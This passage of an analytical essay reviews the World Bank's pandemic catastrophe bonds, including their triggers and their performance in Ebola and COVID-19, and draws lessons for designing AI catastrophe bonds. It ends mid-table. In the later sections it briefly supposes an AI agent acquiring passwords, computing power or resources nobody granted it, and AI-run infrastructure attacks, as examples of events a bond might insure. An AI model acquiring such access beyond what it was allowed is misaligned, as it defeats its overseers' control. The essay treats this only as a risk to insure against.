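# The World Bank's pandemic bonds as a warning for AI catastrophe insurance

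## What the pandemic facility was and how its bonds worked

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) was a fund at the World Bank, the development lender owned by 189 governments, for sending money quickly to poor countries during a large epidemic. The Bank announced it in 2016 and closed it in April 2021. Most of its capacity came from catastrophe bonds, which private investors bought in 2017 and which would cost them some or all of their money if an epidemic met the conditions in the contract. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that the bonds and the swaps sold alongside them paid $195.84 million for COVID-19 in April 2020. They had paid nothing for a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the Bank did not renew them when they matured in July 2020. Writers on insurance now discuss similar bonds for AI catastrophes, meaning harm caused by or through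 an AI system, such as a failure of critical infrastructure, that is too large for ordinary insurers to cover. The PEF gives people who design or assess such bonds a worked example with a known outcome.

### Catastrophe bonds and their triggers

A catastrophe bond is insurance in the form of a loan. An ordinary insurer holds much less money than it has promised to pay in total, because it does not expect all its promises to come due at once. But investors in a catastrophe bond hand over the full potential payout at the start.

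The World Bank describes the standard arrangement in a note on MultiCat, a platform for governments that want to issue catastrophe bonds. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for the one transaction, sells the bond and puts the investors' money in AAA-rated assets as collateral. Each year the insured country pays the company a premium, and the company pays investors a coupon made up of that premium plus the return on the collateral. If the term (normally three to five years) passes without a qualifying disaster, the investors get their principal back. If one happens, the company sells the assets and gives all or part of the proceeds to the country, which never has to repay them.

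Full collateral protects the insured if the same disaster bankrupts the insurer. It is also costly because every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of capital, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, attributes the high premium on catastrophe bonds to this. Investors accept the risk partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market, so a loss on the bond is unlikely to coincide with losses on their other investments.

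The contract also has to define the disaster. An indemnity trigger bases payment on losses that the insured side has proved and an assessor has checked. The payment closely matches the real damage, but it can't be made until the damage is complete and the parties agree on its size. A parametric trigger uses measured quantities instead. When the World Bank (2017) issued $360 million of bonds for Mexico in August 2017, the contract tied payment to the location and severity of an earthquake or tropical cyclone, so nobody had to inspect buildings.

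That makes a parametric trigger fast. The Financial Protection Forum's *Parametric Insurance for Disaster Response* puts the time to payment at about two weeks, and recommends this kind of cover for immediate relief, not for rebuilding. The trade-off for this speed is basis risk, the risk that the payout doesn't match the loss. An earthquake just outside the mapped zone can destroy a town without triggering a payout, while a violent one under empty land can trigger the full payout. Better measurement and a better formula reduce basis risk, but no index tracks losses perfectly.

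### From the Ebola epidemic to the 2017 issue

The World Bank wanted the facility, above all, to provide money quickly, because funding for the Ebola response in West Africa had arrived late. In March 2014 the government of Guinea reported 49 cases of Ebola and 29 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). According to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*, sizeable sums did not reach the response until October, and the number of cases had risen tenfold in the preceding three months. Donor countries eventually committed some $7 billion. More than 11,000 people died, and the Bank estimated the economic damage to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone at about $2.8 billion.

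A much smaller amount in early summer 2014 might have done more than the billions that followed. The Bank estimated that the PEF, had it existed, could have released about $100 million as early as July. Michael Bennett, who led the work at the Bank's treasury, told Euromoney that his team had tested the design against past outbreaks, asking when they would have wanted money and how much. The estimate therefore deserves some caution, since a trigger designed with the 2014 outbreak in mind will naturally perform well on it. Doug Fullam of AIR Worldwide, which modelled the risk, warned in the same article that the next event was likely to be very different and that the triggers should not be too specific.

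Jim Yong Kim, a physician who was then the Bank's president, championed the idea. Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, traces it to a talk Kim gave at Georgetown University in January 2015. The Bank formally announced the facility in May 2016 at a meeting of G7 finance ministers in Sendai, Japan, and Fortune (2016) reported a first contribution of $50 million from the Japanese government. Swiss Re and Munich Re, two of the largest reinsurers, helped the Bank structure the bonds. The Bank priced them on 28 June 2017, and the sale settled on 7 July (World Bank, 2017). They were due to mature on 15 July 2020, with an option to extend them month by month for up to a year.

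The bonds released money only after an outbreak had reached thresholds defined in a 386-page prospectus. Kim later told an audience that when Ebola struck, cash would go out "with the first case", which the bonds could not do.

### The two windows

The PEF paid out through two windows. The insurance window consisted of the bonds and swaps, worth up to $425 million, and paid only when an outbreak met the trigger. The cash window opened in 2018 and held donors' money, beginning with €50 million from Germany. It was mainly for diseases the insurance did not cover and outbreaks that fell short of the trigger, though it could also supplement an insurance payment that was too small or too slow. Once a steering body decided to use the cash window, funds could move within days.

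Japan and Germany financed the facility at the start, and Australia joined later. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association (IDA), also contributed. Alloway puts the three governments' donations at about $205 million, which covered the premiums and the cash window. The three governments also held the votes on the steering body. WHO and the Bank sat on it without a vote, and it had seats for UNICEF and two eligible countries, at one stage Haiti and Liberia. The insured countries therefore neither paid for the cover nor controlled it. This is unusual because the buyer of an insurance policy is normally the one who suffers if its terms are poor.

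Only the poorest countries, the 77 members of IDA, could receive money. The World Bank could send grants to their governments or directly to approved responders such as WHO and UNICEF. The trigger, however, also counted cases outside these countries. For most diseases it included cases in about 90 middle-income territories, and for pandemic influenza it included cases anywhere in the world.

The payout conditions were based on the number of deaths, the speed of spread and whether the disease had crossed a border. They differed by disease and stayed fixed for the life of the bonds. All the data came from WHO, which relied on what governments reported. Unlike an earthquake bond, which can use seismometer readings, an epidemic bond depends on officials who may have reasons to delay bad news. One argument for insurance after 2014 was that the prospect of a payout might encourage them to report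 early.

The bonds and swaps came in two classes with different diseases and different levels of risk.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza; coronavirus, for at most 16.67% of the class | Filoviruses (Ebola, Marburg), coronavirus, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
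| Total cover | $275 million | $150 million |
| Coupon on the bonds | Six-month LIBOR + 6.50% | Six-month LIBOR + 11.10% |
| Risk margin | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Modelled chance of a payout, per year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss, per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |

A swap transfers the same risk as a bond, but the counterparty doesn't lend the Bank money up front. It collects a premium and owes the money if the outbreak meets the trigger. The Bank used both forms because it doubted that bond buyers alone would take on so much of an unfamiliar risk. Some catastrophe bond funds may hold only natural disaster risk, and insurers and reinsurers often prefer swaps.

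The Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, issued the bonds directly under a "capital at risk" programme it had created in 2014. The standard arrangement uses a separate company to hold the investors' money in a collateral account. Investors in the pandemic bonds relied on the Bank's own AAA credit instead, which made the transaction simpler and cheaper.

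Because the bonds and swaps were divided into classes, no single outbreak could draw on the full $425 million. An influenza pandemic could release at most the $275 million in Class A, and an Ebola epidemic at most the $150 million in Class B. The ceiling for a coronavirus was all of Class B plus a sixth of Class A, or $195.84 million, which the facility eventually paid. Headlines about a $500 million facility overstated what a country could expect in any one emergency, since that figure also included the cash window and future donor commitments.

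### What investors earned and what the model predicted

Published figures for the return differ slightly. The Bank's term sheet gives coupons of 6.50% and 11.10% above six-month LIBOR, then the standard benchmark for lending between banks. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade directory of catastrophe bonds, gives 6.9% and 11.5%. According to Euromoney, the higher figures are the risk margins, equivalent to LIBOR plus 6.5% and 11.1%.

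It does not explain the gap of 0.4 percentage points, but other World Bank documents suggest a source. The World Bank's later prospectus *Bond IBRD-Global 0% (XS2368221680) in USD* (2021) sets the interest rate as the sum of a benchmark, a funding margin and a risk margin. The funding margin would reflect what the Bank pays as an ordinary borrower, and a borrower with an AAA rating could pay less than LIBOR. If the funding margin were −0.40%, the Class A rate would be LIBOR − 0.40% + 6.90%, or LIBOR + 6.50%, and the same subtraction gives the coupon on Class B. The Mexican bonds of August 2017 have nearly the same gap, 0.38 points on each of their three classes.

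On this reading, the donors paid the risk margin and the Bank paid the rest as its normal cost of borrowing. This fits *Pandemic bonds* (2021), in which the British Government Actuary's Department reports that the Bank and the donor governments each funded part of the coupons. The risk margin is therefore the better measure of what the insurance cost, and "risk premium" refers to it from here on. Alloway slightly overstates what investors received by describing 6.9% and 11.5% as premiums over LIBOR.

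A bond's expected loss is the share of its money that a model predicts it will pay out in an average year. It was 3.57% for Class A and 7.74% for Class B. For the bonds and swaps together, these rates imply an average payout of about $21 million a year. If the swaps carried the same rates as the bonds, the risk premium on the same amount was about $36 million a year. The modeled chance of any payout in a given year was roughly one in twenty for Class A and one in eleven for Class B, or about 14% and 26% over three years.

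These probabilities are high for a catastrophe bond because of the PEF's purpose. Earlier bonds linked to mortality repaid insurers after an extreme event had ended. The PEF was supposed to pay while an outbreak was still growing, so its trigger had to be set at a lower level of severity, which outbreaks would reach more often.

All the probabilities came from AIR Worldwide, which the Bank chose over several competitors. The company simulated a million outbreaks across 24,000 municipalities, following each outbreak day by day, typically for 15 to 18 months. Epidemics are too rare to supply frequencies directly, and past ones occurred in a less connected world, so the model combined historical data with assumptions about how pathogens spread and how well local health systems would cope. Investors had four weeks to study the offer, and many could run their own models.

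AIR had predicted how often outbreaks would meet the trigger, and as the calculation agent it also judged whether a particular outbreak had met it. It had little discretion as agent because the contract specified both the data and the formula. Still, the donors and the insured countries depended on one firm's understanding of the trigger both before and after the sale.

Orders reached $850 million for the $425 million on offer, so the Bank's statement that the deal was "oversubscribed by 200%" presumably means that orders came to 200% of the amount available. The Bank had first suggested a margin of 7.25% to 8% for Class A and 12.25% to 13% for Class B, and it cut both in several steps as orders came in. Specialist catastrophe bond funds took 61.7% of the Class A bonds. Pension funds were the largest buyers of the riskier Class B, with 42.1%. Most catastrophe bonds cover American storms and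 earthquakes, so a pandemic bond gave these investors a different risk as well as a high return. The strong demand is good evidence that the terms suited investors, but it doesn't show whether the trigger would suit the countries that needed the money.

### The connection with AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds modeled on those for hurricanes and earthquakes. No such market exists yet, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger. The PEF may be a closer precedent than an earthquake bond, because an epidemic, like some AI failures, can spread while people are still trying to measure and stop it. But no author appears to have explicitly used the PEF as a warning about AI bonds, and advocates of such bonds who mention it use it to illustrate how a parametric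 trigger works. The warning is therefore an inference from separate literatures on epidemic finance and AI insurance, and its strength depends on how similar the two risks are.

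## How the trigger performed in Ebola and COVID-19

According to the World Bank, formal monitoring for a possible payout from the insurance window began three times, for Lassa fever in Nigeria in 2018, for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), and for COVID-19. Only COVID-19 led to a payout.

### The conditions for a coronavirus payout

The World Bank lists six trigger conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to be met at the same time. Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, a 2020 commentary on the bonds, gives the separate death threshold for Class A.

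| Condition | Requirement | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 250 or more on a rolling count | Show that the outbreak is active |
| Deaths | 250 for Class B, 2,500 for Class A | Measure severity, and make Class A harder to trigger |
| Duration | 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak | Give volatile early data time to settle |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of all cases confirmed | Exclude outbreaks made up mostly of suspected cases |
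| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | Restrict the cover to international outbreaks |
| Growth | Cases growing at an "exponential" rate, as certified by AIR Worldwide | Show that the outbreak is still getting worse |

The counts of deaths and growth combined IDA countries with IBRD countries, the World Bank's middle-income borrowers, which include China.

The Bank says it chose the triggers with WHO using historical data, but it does not explain each condition, so the purposes in the table are partly inferred. Meenan counts seven conditions in *The future of pandemic financing*. The seventh may be a rule, mentioned in Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*, that the outbreak had to affect at least one IDA or IBRD country, which the death threshold already guaranteed.

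Growth was the hardest condition to understand. AIR, the calculation agent, ran the test on WHO's figures for two consecutive weeks and reported three days after the second week ended. If the outbreak didn't meet the condition, AIR moved forward a week and repeated the test. DBRS Morningstar (2020), a rating agency, explains that the growth rate had to be positive over a rolling 12 weeks. Meenan describes the requirement as an acceleration in newly reported cases, which is stricter than an increase in the total. For example, an outbreak with a steady 1,000 new cases a week isn't accelerating, even though its total keeps rising.

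Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, note that outsiders could not quickly replicate the calculation because the method and data were not accessible enough. They suggest that the condition was meant to show that an epidemic would still require funding when the money arrived, and perhaps to reassure investors wary of an unfamiliar risk. Meenan, a risk finance specialist at the Centre for Disaster Protection, doubts that investors asked for it, since the added complexity gave them a reason to charge more. He thinks the motive was more likely cost, because an extra condition makes a payout rarer and so lowers the premium. Both accounts are informed guesses, since the parties negotiated in private.

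### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The DRC's tenth recorded Ebola outbreak began on 1 August 2018, lasted into 2020 and killed almost 2,300 people. *Global health futures?* (Erikson 2019), an anthropological study of the bonds, reports that the contract set the Ebola payout at 30% of the $150 million in Class B at 250 confirmed deaths, 60% at 750 and the full amount at 2,500. Deaths passed 250 in December 2018, and the log kept by Artemis shows almost 1,400 by June 2019. If deaths had been the only condition, the insurance would have paid out $90 million by then, in two payments of $45 million.

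The condition on spread prevented a payout. The contract required 20 deaths in Uganda, which Ebola reached in June 2019. Madhav and colleagues count four, all connected with a family that had crossed the border for treatment. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that Uganda may have undercounted deaths, but gives no evidence that the true number reached 20. The outbreak may also have failed the condition on growth, since Erikson wrote in October 2019 that the analysis of the growth rate was still under way. The rule on spread depended on where people died, and Alloway reports that investors asked whether bodies carried across a border would trigger a payment.

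The cash window, which needed only a decision by the donors' steering body, paid $11.4 million for the DRC's ninth Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the tenth in 2019. All $61.4 million went to WHO and UNICEF at the government's request. According to the Bank's dates, none of the $50 million had arrived when deaths passed 250 in December 2018. The steering body could decide only after it received a request and a response plan.

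Olga Jonas, an economist who spent more than three decades at the World Bank, said the bonds were designed to fail. She told Alloway that the triggers "had to be late" and complicated, to make a payout less likely. In *The devil's in the detail*, a review of new ways to finance pandemic response, Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) largely side with the critics and quote Jonas's remark that the facility "waits for people to die". During the outbreak, the Bank's adviser Mukesh Chawla defended the bonds in Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*, saying they helped to fill the gap between the start of an outbreak and the arrival of large-scale relief.

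Madhav and colleagues make a more specific defence, arguing that the trigger rightly excluded an outbreak that stayed almost entirely in one country because the facility existed to fund responses to epidemics in several. Critics should have attacked the choice of what to insure rather than the trigger.

Jonas's charge is wrong if taken literally. AIR estimated a 9.44% annual chance of a Class B payout, investors received a return that reflected that risk, and the bonds did pay within three years. A weaker version of the charge is defensible, and the more sympathetic writers say something close to it. Meenan accepts that the growth condition made a payout less likely, and Madhav and colleagues attribute the trigger's complexity partly to a limited budget.

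The defence by Madhav and colleagues also fails to answer the main objection. The facility was supposed to help stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, and for that purpose money helps most before a disease has killed 20 people in a second country. The spread condition suited West Africa in 2014, where Ebola had struck three countries, and they say that Class B was aimed at epidemics of that kind. Elsewhere in the paper they warn against building a trigger around the most recent disaster, but they do not apply that warning to the spread condition.

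The Bank had also promised in its brochure, as quoted by the Center for Global Development, that the insurance would pay "within days of an outbreak", but the threshold of 250 deaths made that almost impossible.

### COVID-19 from outbreak to payout

The dates below come mainly from the World Bank and Artemis. The second column shows the number of days since 31 December 2019, when China informed WHO of the new virus and the event officially began under the bonds.

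| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | 30 | WHO declares an international public health emergency |
| 26 February | 57 | Deaths in China stand at 2,715, above the thresholds for both classes |
| 27 February | 58 | Iran reports 26 deaths, making it the second country above 20 |
| 2 March | 62 | Some price sheets show Class B bonds at 5 cents on the dollar |
| 11 March | 71 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
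| 23 March | 83 | The 12-week period ends |
| 9 April | 100 | AIR reports that the outbreak has failed the growth test |
| 16 April | 107 | AIR reports that growth met the condition as of 31 March |
| 27 April | 118 | The steering body allocates the money to 64 countries |
| 30 September | 274 | The last transfers are complete |

WHO's emergency declaration had no effect on the bonds because the contract did not refer to it. AIR's positive report came 11 weeks after that declaration. Madhav and colleagues put the gap at about five weeks because they date the emergency to 11 March.

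Quoted prices suggest that investors considered the loss of Class B nearly certain six weeks before AIR confirmed it, although these were not completed sales. In late February the average bid for Class B was 45 to 55 cents on the dollar, and by 2 March some sellers were seeking bids as low as 5 cents. Quotes for Class A fell to between 75 and 80 cents, a bigger discount than the 16.67% its holders could lose because of a coronavirus.

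By 22 March WHO had counted 292,142 cases in 187 countries and territories, according to Euromoney, but the outbreak still failed the first growth test. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet* explains that the calculation combined all IDA and IBRD countries, and the steady decline in China's cases outweighed the growth elsewhere. China's deaths had satisfied the severity conditions in February, but in April its recovery delayed a payment to countries where the epidemic was only beginning.

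Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting* attributes the failure to a different weakness, the trigger's dependence on poor countries' ability to report cases. The two explanations are compatible because a country that tests few people reports few new cases, however fast the disease is spreading, and so does little to offset a fall in China's new cases.

Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic bonds* reports that AIR's finding bound both the Bank and the investors. Nobody could overrule it on the ground that a pandemic was plainly in progress. Bondholders still expected to lose money. Insurance Journal's *Pandemic Bonds Get Stay of Execution but Prospect of Wipeout Looms* (2020) found Class B quoted at just over 10% of face value, almost unchanged from before the test.

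Professional analysts could not predict the payout date. The commentary in Next Finance expected a payout on 24 March, as soon as the 12 weeks ended. After the first test failed, DBRS Morningstar applied the prescribed formula and estimated that growth might turn positive in late May, once China's early surge had dropped out of the 12-week period. But the outbreak passed the next test. Meenan warns against treating the payout as proof of a sound design, because a slightly different path of reported cases could easily have prevented it.

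The amount followed directly from the contract:

- Class A: 16.67% of $275 million = $45.84 million
- Class B: 100% of $150 million = $150 million
- Total: $195.84 million

Bondholders lost $132.5 million and the swap counterparties paid $63.34 million, together 46% of the facility's $425 million of cover. Class A bondholders kept five-sixths of their principal because a coronavirus, not influenza, caused the pandemic. The Government Actuary's Department notes that no coronavirus had caused a pandemic before.

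Split equally, the money would have given each of the 64 countries about $3.06 million. The actual grants ranged from $1 million to $15 million, depending on population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile and conflict-affected states. Testing therefore mattered a second time, because a country that found few of its infections could expect a smaller share.

### Whether the money came too late

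Tacheva and colleagues report that Jonas called the bonds "too little, too late" before they had paid anything for COVID-19. The "too late" criticism rests partly on how quickly the cost of fighting an epidemic rises. The Center for Global Development cites WHO's estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The bonds needed more than 14 weeks at best to pay out, and the cost of controlling Ebola rose about a hundredfold over roughly that time.

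The Bank replies that the money reached the poorest countries early in their own epidemics. When the outbreak met the last condition, IDA countries had 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total. In April, Artemis also cited some experts who said developing countries were four to six weeks behind the hardest-hit places.

But Artemis dates the figure of 4,653 cases to 31 March, and nobody knew that growth had met the condition until AIR reported 16 days later. *IDA payments from PEF pandemic bonds & swaps to begin next week*, also from Artemis, gives 35,195 cases by 24 April, or 1.34% of the world total. That is a 7.6-fold increase in 24 days, with cases doubling about every eight days. If growth was steady, there were about 18,000 cases when AIR reported, more than two weeks before the first transfers. Low testing also makes the Bank's figure look better than it should. Meenan notes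 that the 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, so the virus had already reached most of the 77 that were eligible.

Failing the first growth test delayed the payout by only a week, although critics concentrated on the growth condition. The 12-week wait took the first 83 of the 274 days between the official start and the last transfer. Measuring growth and repeating the test took another 24 days, and allocating the money took 11. Moving the money from the facility to governments and aid agencies took the remaining 156 days. The Bank expected the first payments in early May, so some of the money could move much sooner, but a better trigger would not have shortened this last stage. Madhav and colleagues also want future schemes to disburse money faster and publish clearer rules for dividing it.

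The money came far too late to contain the virus, but it could still buy protective equipment and expand testing in countries where cases were rising fast. Madhav and colleagues compare the PEF to schemes that pay after weeks or months to slow transmission and relieve hospitals. That is a reasonable use of insurance, but Kim had promised money to stop an outbreak at the first case.

The Bank could also spend its own money before the bonds pay, then use the payout to reimburse itself. The Center for Global Development observes that the Bank had already committed funds to IDA countries, including about $10 billion in new money, before the bonds paid. This reduces the harm that a slow trigger does to patients, but the insurance then protects the Bank's budget instead of speeding up the response.

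### The end of the facility

The bonds and swaps matured on 15 July 2020, while the pandemic was still spreading, and the Bank let the insurance lapse. It had been planning a second issue but cancelled it. Alloway found that the Bank announced this in a single line on its website. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, which had bought some of the original bonds, told her that the firm would probably have invested in a new series that excluded COVID-19. Such a series would have left the poorest countries without cover for the epidemic they were facing.

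Kim, who had left the Bank in 2019, said that the facility's "perceived 'failure'" should be studied and that the Bank had raised as much money for it as it could at the time. The PEF formally closed on 30 April 2021. More than four years later, Madhav and colleagues wrote that a proper independent evaluation was still to come.

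## Choosing what makes an AI catastrophe bond pay

Existing proposals for AI catastrophe bonds leave much of the trigger undecided. AI Frontiers considers several options. Payouts based on court awards would closely match the harm but take a long time. Payouts based on measurable events, such as an AI system independently gaining access to resources above a set threshold, would be quick, but someone would have to work out which events reliably signal a catastrophe. A trigger based on total AI-related losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was at fault, but it would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness across all developers. AI Frontiers expects early bonds to combine these approaches. In its example, a specified technical failure moves the investors' money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability releases it.

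In a rival design, the AI risk bond, each developer writes its own trigger before the sale. Advocates argue that outsiders cannot list in advance everything an unpredictable system might do. Accredited auditors rate the developer's safety practices and the credibility of its trigger, and investors are supposed to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too lenient, narrow or vague. Advocates cite the PEF as a model of an index trigger without examining how it performed.

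Investors have good reason to penalise a vague trigger, because they can't price it. They have much less reason to penalise a narrow one, since they lose money only when the bond pays. The design's own pricing model implies as much. Investors lose everything with probability *p* and otherwise receive a return *R*. If a safe asset returns *r* and *a* measures their aversion to risk, they are indifferent between the two when:

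1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR))

The left side is fixed, so a smaller *p* goes with a smaller *R*. A developer can therefore cut its costs by writing a trigger that is almost never met. Meenan suspected a similar motive behind the PEF's growth condition. The people an AI catastrophe would hurt need a representative when the parties write the trigger, because the market won't protect their interests.

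### Defining the event

The argument over Ebola in the DRC was largely about what the PEF insured. The terms of an AI bond would similarly have to define when an AI system has caused a disaster. Criminals might use a model to write malicious code and run the attack themselves, or an AI agent might choose the target and carry out every step. Covering only attacks carried out by agents would exclude other AI-assisted attacks that do the same damage, but covering any attack that involves AI could turn the bond into general cyber insurance.

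The contract must also define where one event ends and the next begins. Madhav and colleagues recall the litigation over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center in 2001 were one event or two, with large sums at stake. A flaw in one widely used AI model could cause failures at hundreds of companies over several weeks, and the losses might reach the threshold only if the contract adds them together. Madhav and colleagues raise a similar question about new variants of a virus. The AI equivalent is a new version of a model, so the contract should specify whether cover continues if the developer retrains the model during the term.

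Standard exclusions could leave some of the most important AI catastrophes uncovered. Insurers commonly exclude war and terrorism, and some epidemic policies also exclude biological attacks. A foreign state might well be behind an AI-run attack on a power grid, and investigators might need months to find out. A bond with the usual exclusions might not pay, or the payment could stay in dispute until the investigation ended.

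Madhav and colleagues advise designers to take past events and a wide range of simulated ones, agree which should lead to a payout, and then test a draft trigger on them. There are few past AI catastrophes to test against, so the simulated ones matter more. The lawsuits AI Frontiers describes, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, are a poor guide to infrastructure failures.

### Finding a quantity and a source of data

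The PEF counted deaths, which rise only after an epidemic has spread. The earliest signs of an AI catastrophe might appear inside a developer's systems, such as an agent acquiring passwords or computing power that nobody had given it. A bond triggered by such signs could pay before any damage occurred. But Madhav and colleagues say that a good measure should correlate with the loss and have enough history to show what is normal, and these signs have no such history.

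The developer would also control the readings. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (Ery and Koch, 2026) describes a trade-off between basis risk and moral hazard, which here means the risk that one of the parties influences the payout. With an indemnity trigger, an insurer can misreport its losses or take on more business in the covered region. A parametric trigger is harder to manipulate because it depends on measurements such as wind speed, which nobody controls. A trigger that relied on a developer's own logs would combine the basis risk of a parametric trigger with the moral hazard of an indemnity trigger.

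The PEF could use WHO's published counts, but as of 2026 there is no comparable official data on AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The law provides for anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but not to the public. Both laws depend on developers to report on themselves, much as WHO depended on governments. Public incident databases draw heavily on news reports, so their totals partly reflect what journalists choose to cover.

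A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring damage to public services, such as lost electricity supply. Grid operators record lost supply continuously for their own purposes, and the AI developer plays no part in producing these figures. The figures are available later than a warning from inside the developer's systems would be, but much sooner than a court award or a total of insurance claims.

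Ery and Koch show how to bring such a measure closer to the actual loss. Their trigger for German windstorms combines wind speed with the property exposed and how easily it is damaged, using data that both sides can check. A simple equivalent for a power cut is the energy customers did not receive, multiplied by an agreed cost per unit.

### Deciding the cause and setting the wait

Outage figures can't show whether an AI caused the outage, so someone has to investigate. The PEF's calculation agent only had to apply a formula. An agent for an AI bond would have to judge the cause of an attack from incomplete evidence, so its independence would matter more. AI Frontiers names METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute, which all test AI models, as possible contributors to an index of developers' safety. They have relevant skills, but an organisation that relies on a developer for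 access to its models may find it hard to rule against that developer.

The AI risk bond's rules for auditors would also suit a calculation agent. Under those rules, a neutral body assigns auditors in rotation, and the auditors earn no success fees and cannot sell the developer other services. The contract should also give the agent the right to see the developer's logs, and it should assign the risk modelling to a different firm, since the PEF used the same firm for both jobs.

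The PEF had a 12-week waiting period so that early figures could settle. A grid operator can produce usable figures within hours or days, while tracing an attack can take months. A single waiting period for both would delay use of the grid figures to allow time for tracing the attack.

The escrow design has a severe form of this fault. Its technical test may give a quick result, but victims receive nothing until a court finds someone liable, which can take years. The court may also find that the developer was not liable for what criminals did with its model, in which case the bond pays nothing even though a catastrophe happened. Escrow does stop the money from going back to investors if the bond matures during the case. To speed up payment, the contract could release part of the money based on the outage figures and hold the rest until the investigators report. It should also name the recipients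 and their shares in advance, because dividing and transferring the money added months to the PEF's payout.

### Adding money that a committee can release

Madhav and colleagues think the flexibility of the PEF's cash window is worth keeping. They recommend that any such reserve have a detailed operating manual that states what the money is for and who decides.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the DRC and Uganda shows the limits of a quick decision when no cash is ready. The outbreak was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment, and WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. Under the *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) of the Pandemic Fund, a grant-making fund based at the World Bank, a WHO declaration does not release money automatically. The Fund's staff must arrange a Board meeting within three weeks, and the Board decides whether to act. The full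 process can take up to seven weeks for existing projects and nine for new proposals that the Fund's experts have not reviewed. These limits cover only the time to approve a request, and the money takes longer to arrive.

The Board moved faster than its rules required. The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) announced up to $220.6 million on 29 May, 12 days after the declaration. Up to $175.7 million of this was already in active projects in the DRC and other affected or at-risk countries, and could now be redirected to the outbreak. The other $44.9 million was for projects in Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo, and the Fund would speed up their approval. All of the money depended on requests from the countries or from regional bodies. The World Bank (2026) also drew on existing health projects and its emergency financing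 tools.

Some institutions let one official release a limited sum. Gavi (2026), which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, announced up to $50 million on 29 May, the most its chief executive can approve without the Board. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* lists a $500,000 release dated 17 May, the day of the declaration.

Quick decisions did not put much cash in the field. The Independent Panel's *Emergency Financing for the Ebola Outbreak* (2026) cites figures from Africa's public health agency showing that donors had together pledged over $910 million by 22 June but disbursed less than $90 million. The pledges far exceeded the $517 million that the response plan called for by the end of November, but the cash covered only about a sixth of it. The Panel, which was formed to review the response to COVID-19, could not tell how much of the pledged money was new and warned of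 double counting. Its statement of 24 August, *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), says that donors had disbursed more but reports of unpaid health workers continued. The Panel warned that the outbreak could become the deadliest in Ebola's history.

A reserve for AI catastrophes should therefore hold cash before the disaster, as a bond does, and one official should be able to release a first sum alone. A government's declaration of an AI emergency could convene the committee. But it would be a poor trigger for the bond, for reasons Madhav and colleagues give about health emergencies: declarations involve political judgement, modellers struggle to estimate how likely they are, and the prospect of a payout could influence the decision to declare an emergency.

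### False positives, false negatives and gaming

Madhav and colleagues define a false positive as a payout that exceeds the loss, and a false negative as a serious loss without a payout. An AI agent that crossed a bond's resource threshold during a safety test and harmed nobody would produce a false positive. A devastating attack that destroyed the evidence of its cause could produce a false negative.

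Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. Forty people fall ill, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later, so the policy pays when the outbreak is already over. Investors may call that a false positive, but the country still has to cover what it spent on the response. Engineers might similarly restore power before an AI catastrophe bond pays, so the contract should allow the money to reimburse earlier spending.

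Requiring proof of loss would reduce false positives, but it would bring back some of the complexity of an indemnity trigger. Another option is to move unspent money from a false positive into the committee's reserve to pay for a false negative. Madhav and colleagues consider this possible in theory but hard to run and to defend politically.

They also doubt that countries would let an epidemic grow to collect a payout. They find it more plausible that the prospect of money would improve surveillance, although investors would then face more payouts than they had priced in. An AI developer, however, may hold the evidence that decides the case, and it has a reason to withhold or delete its logs. Even if the bond covers some of its liability, a finding against the developer could damage its reputation and expose it to claims above the bond's limit.

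The contract could presume that an AI caused the attack if the developer failed to produce its logs within, say, ten days. But if the payout went towards the developer's own liabilities, the developer could collect by withholding the logs. The contract would need to require a developer that did this to repay the investors. A safer arrangement is to copy the logs continuously to an outside custodian, before anyone knows which of them will matter.

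### Testing the two proposals

Madhav and colleagues set five criteria for a trigger and judge that the PEF fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. The table applies these criteria to the two AI proposals.

| Criterion | Escrow followed by a court finding | Trigger written by the developer |
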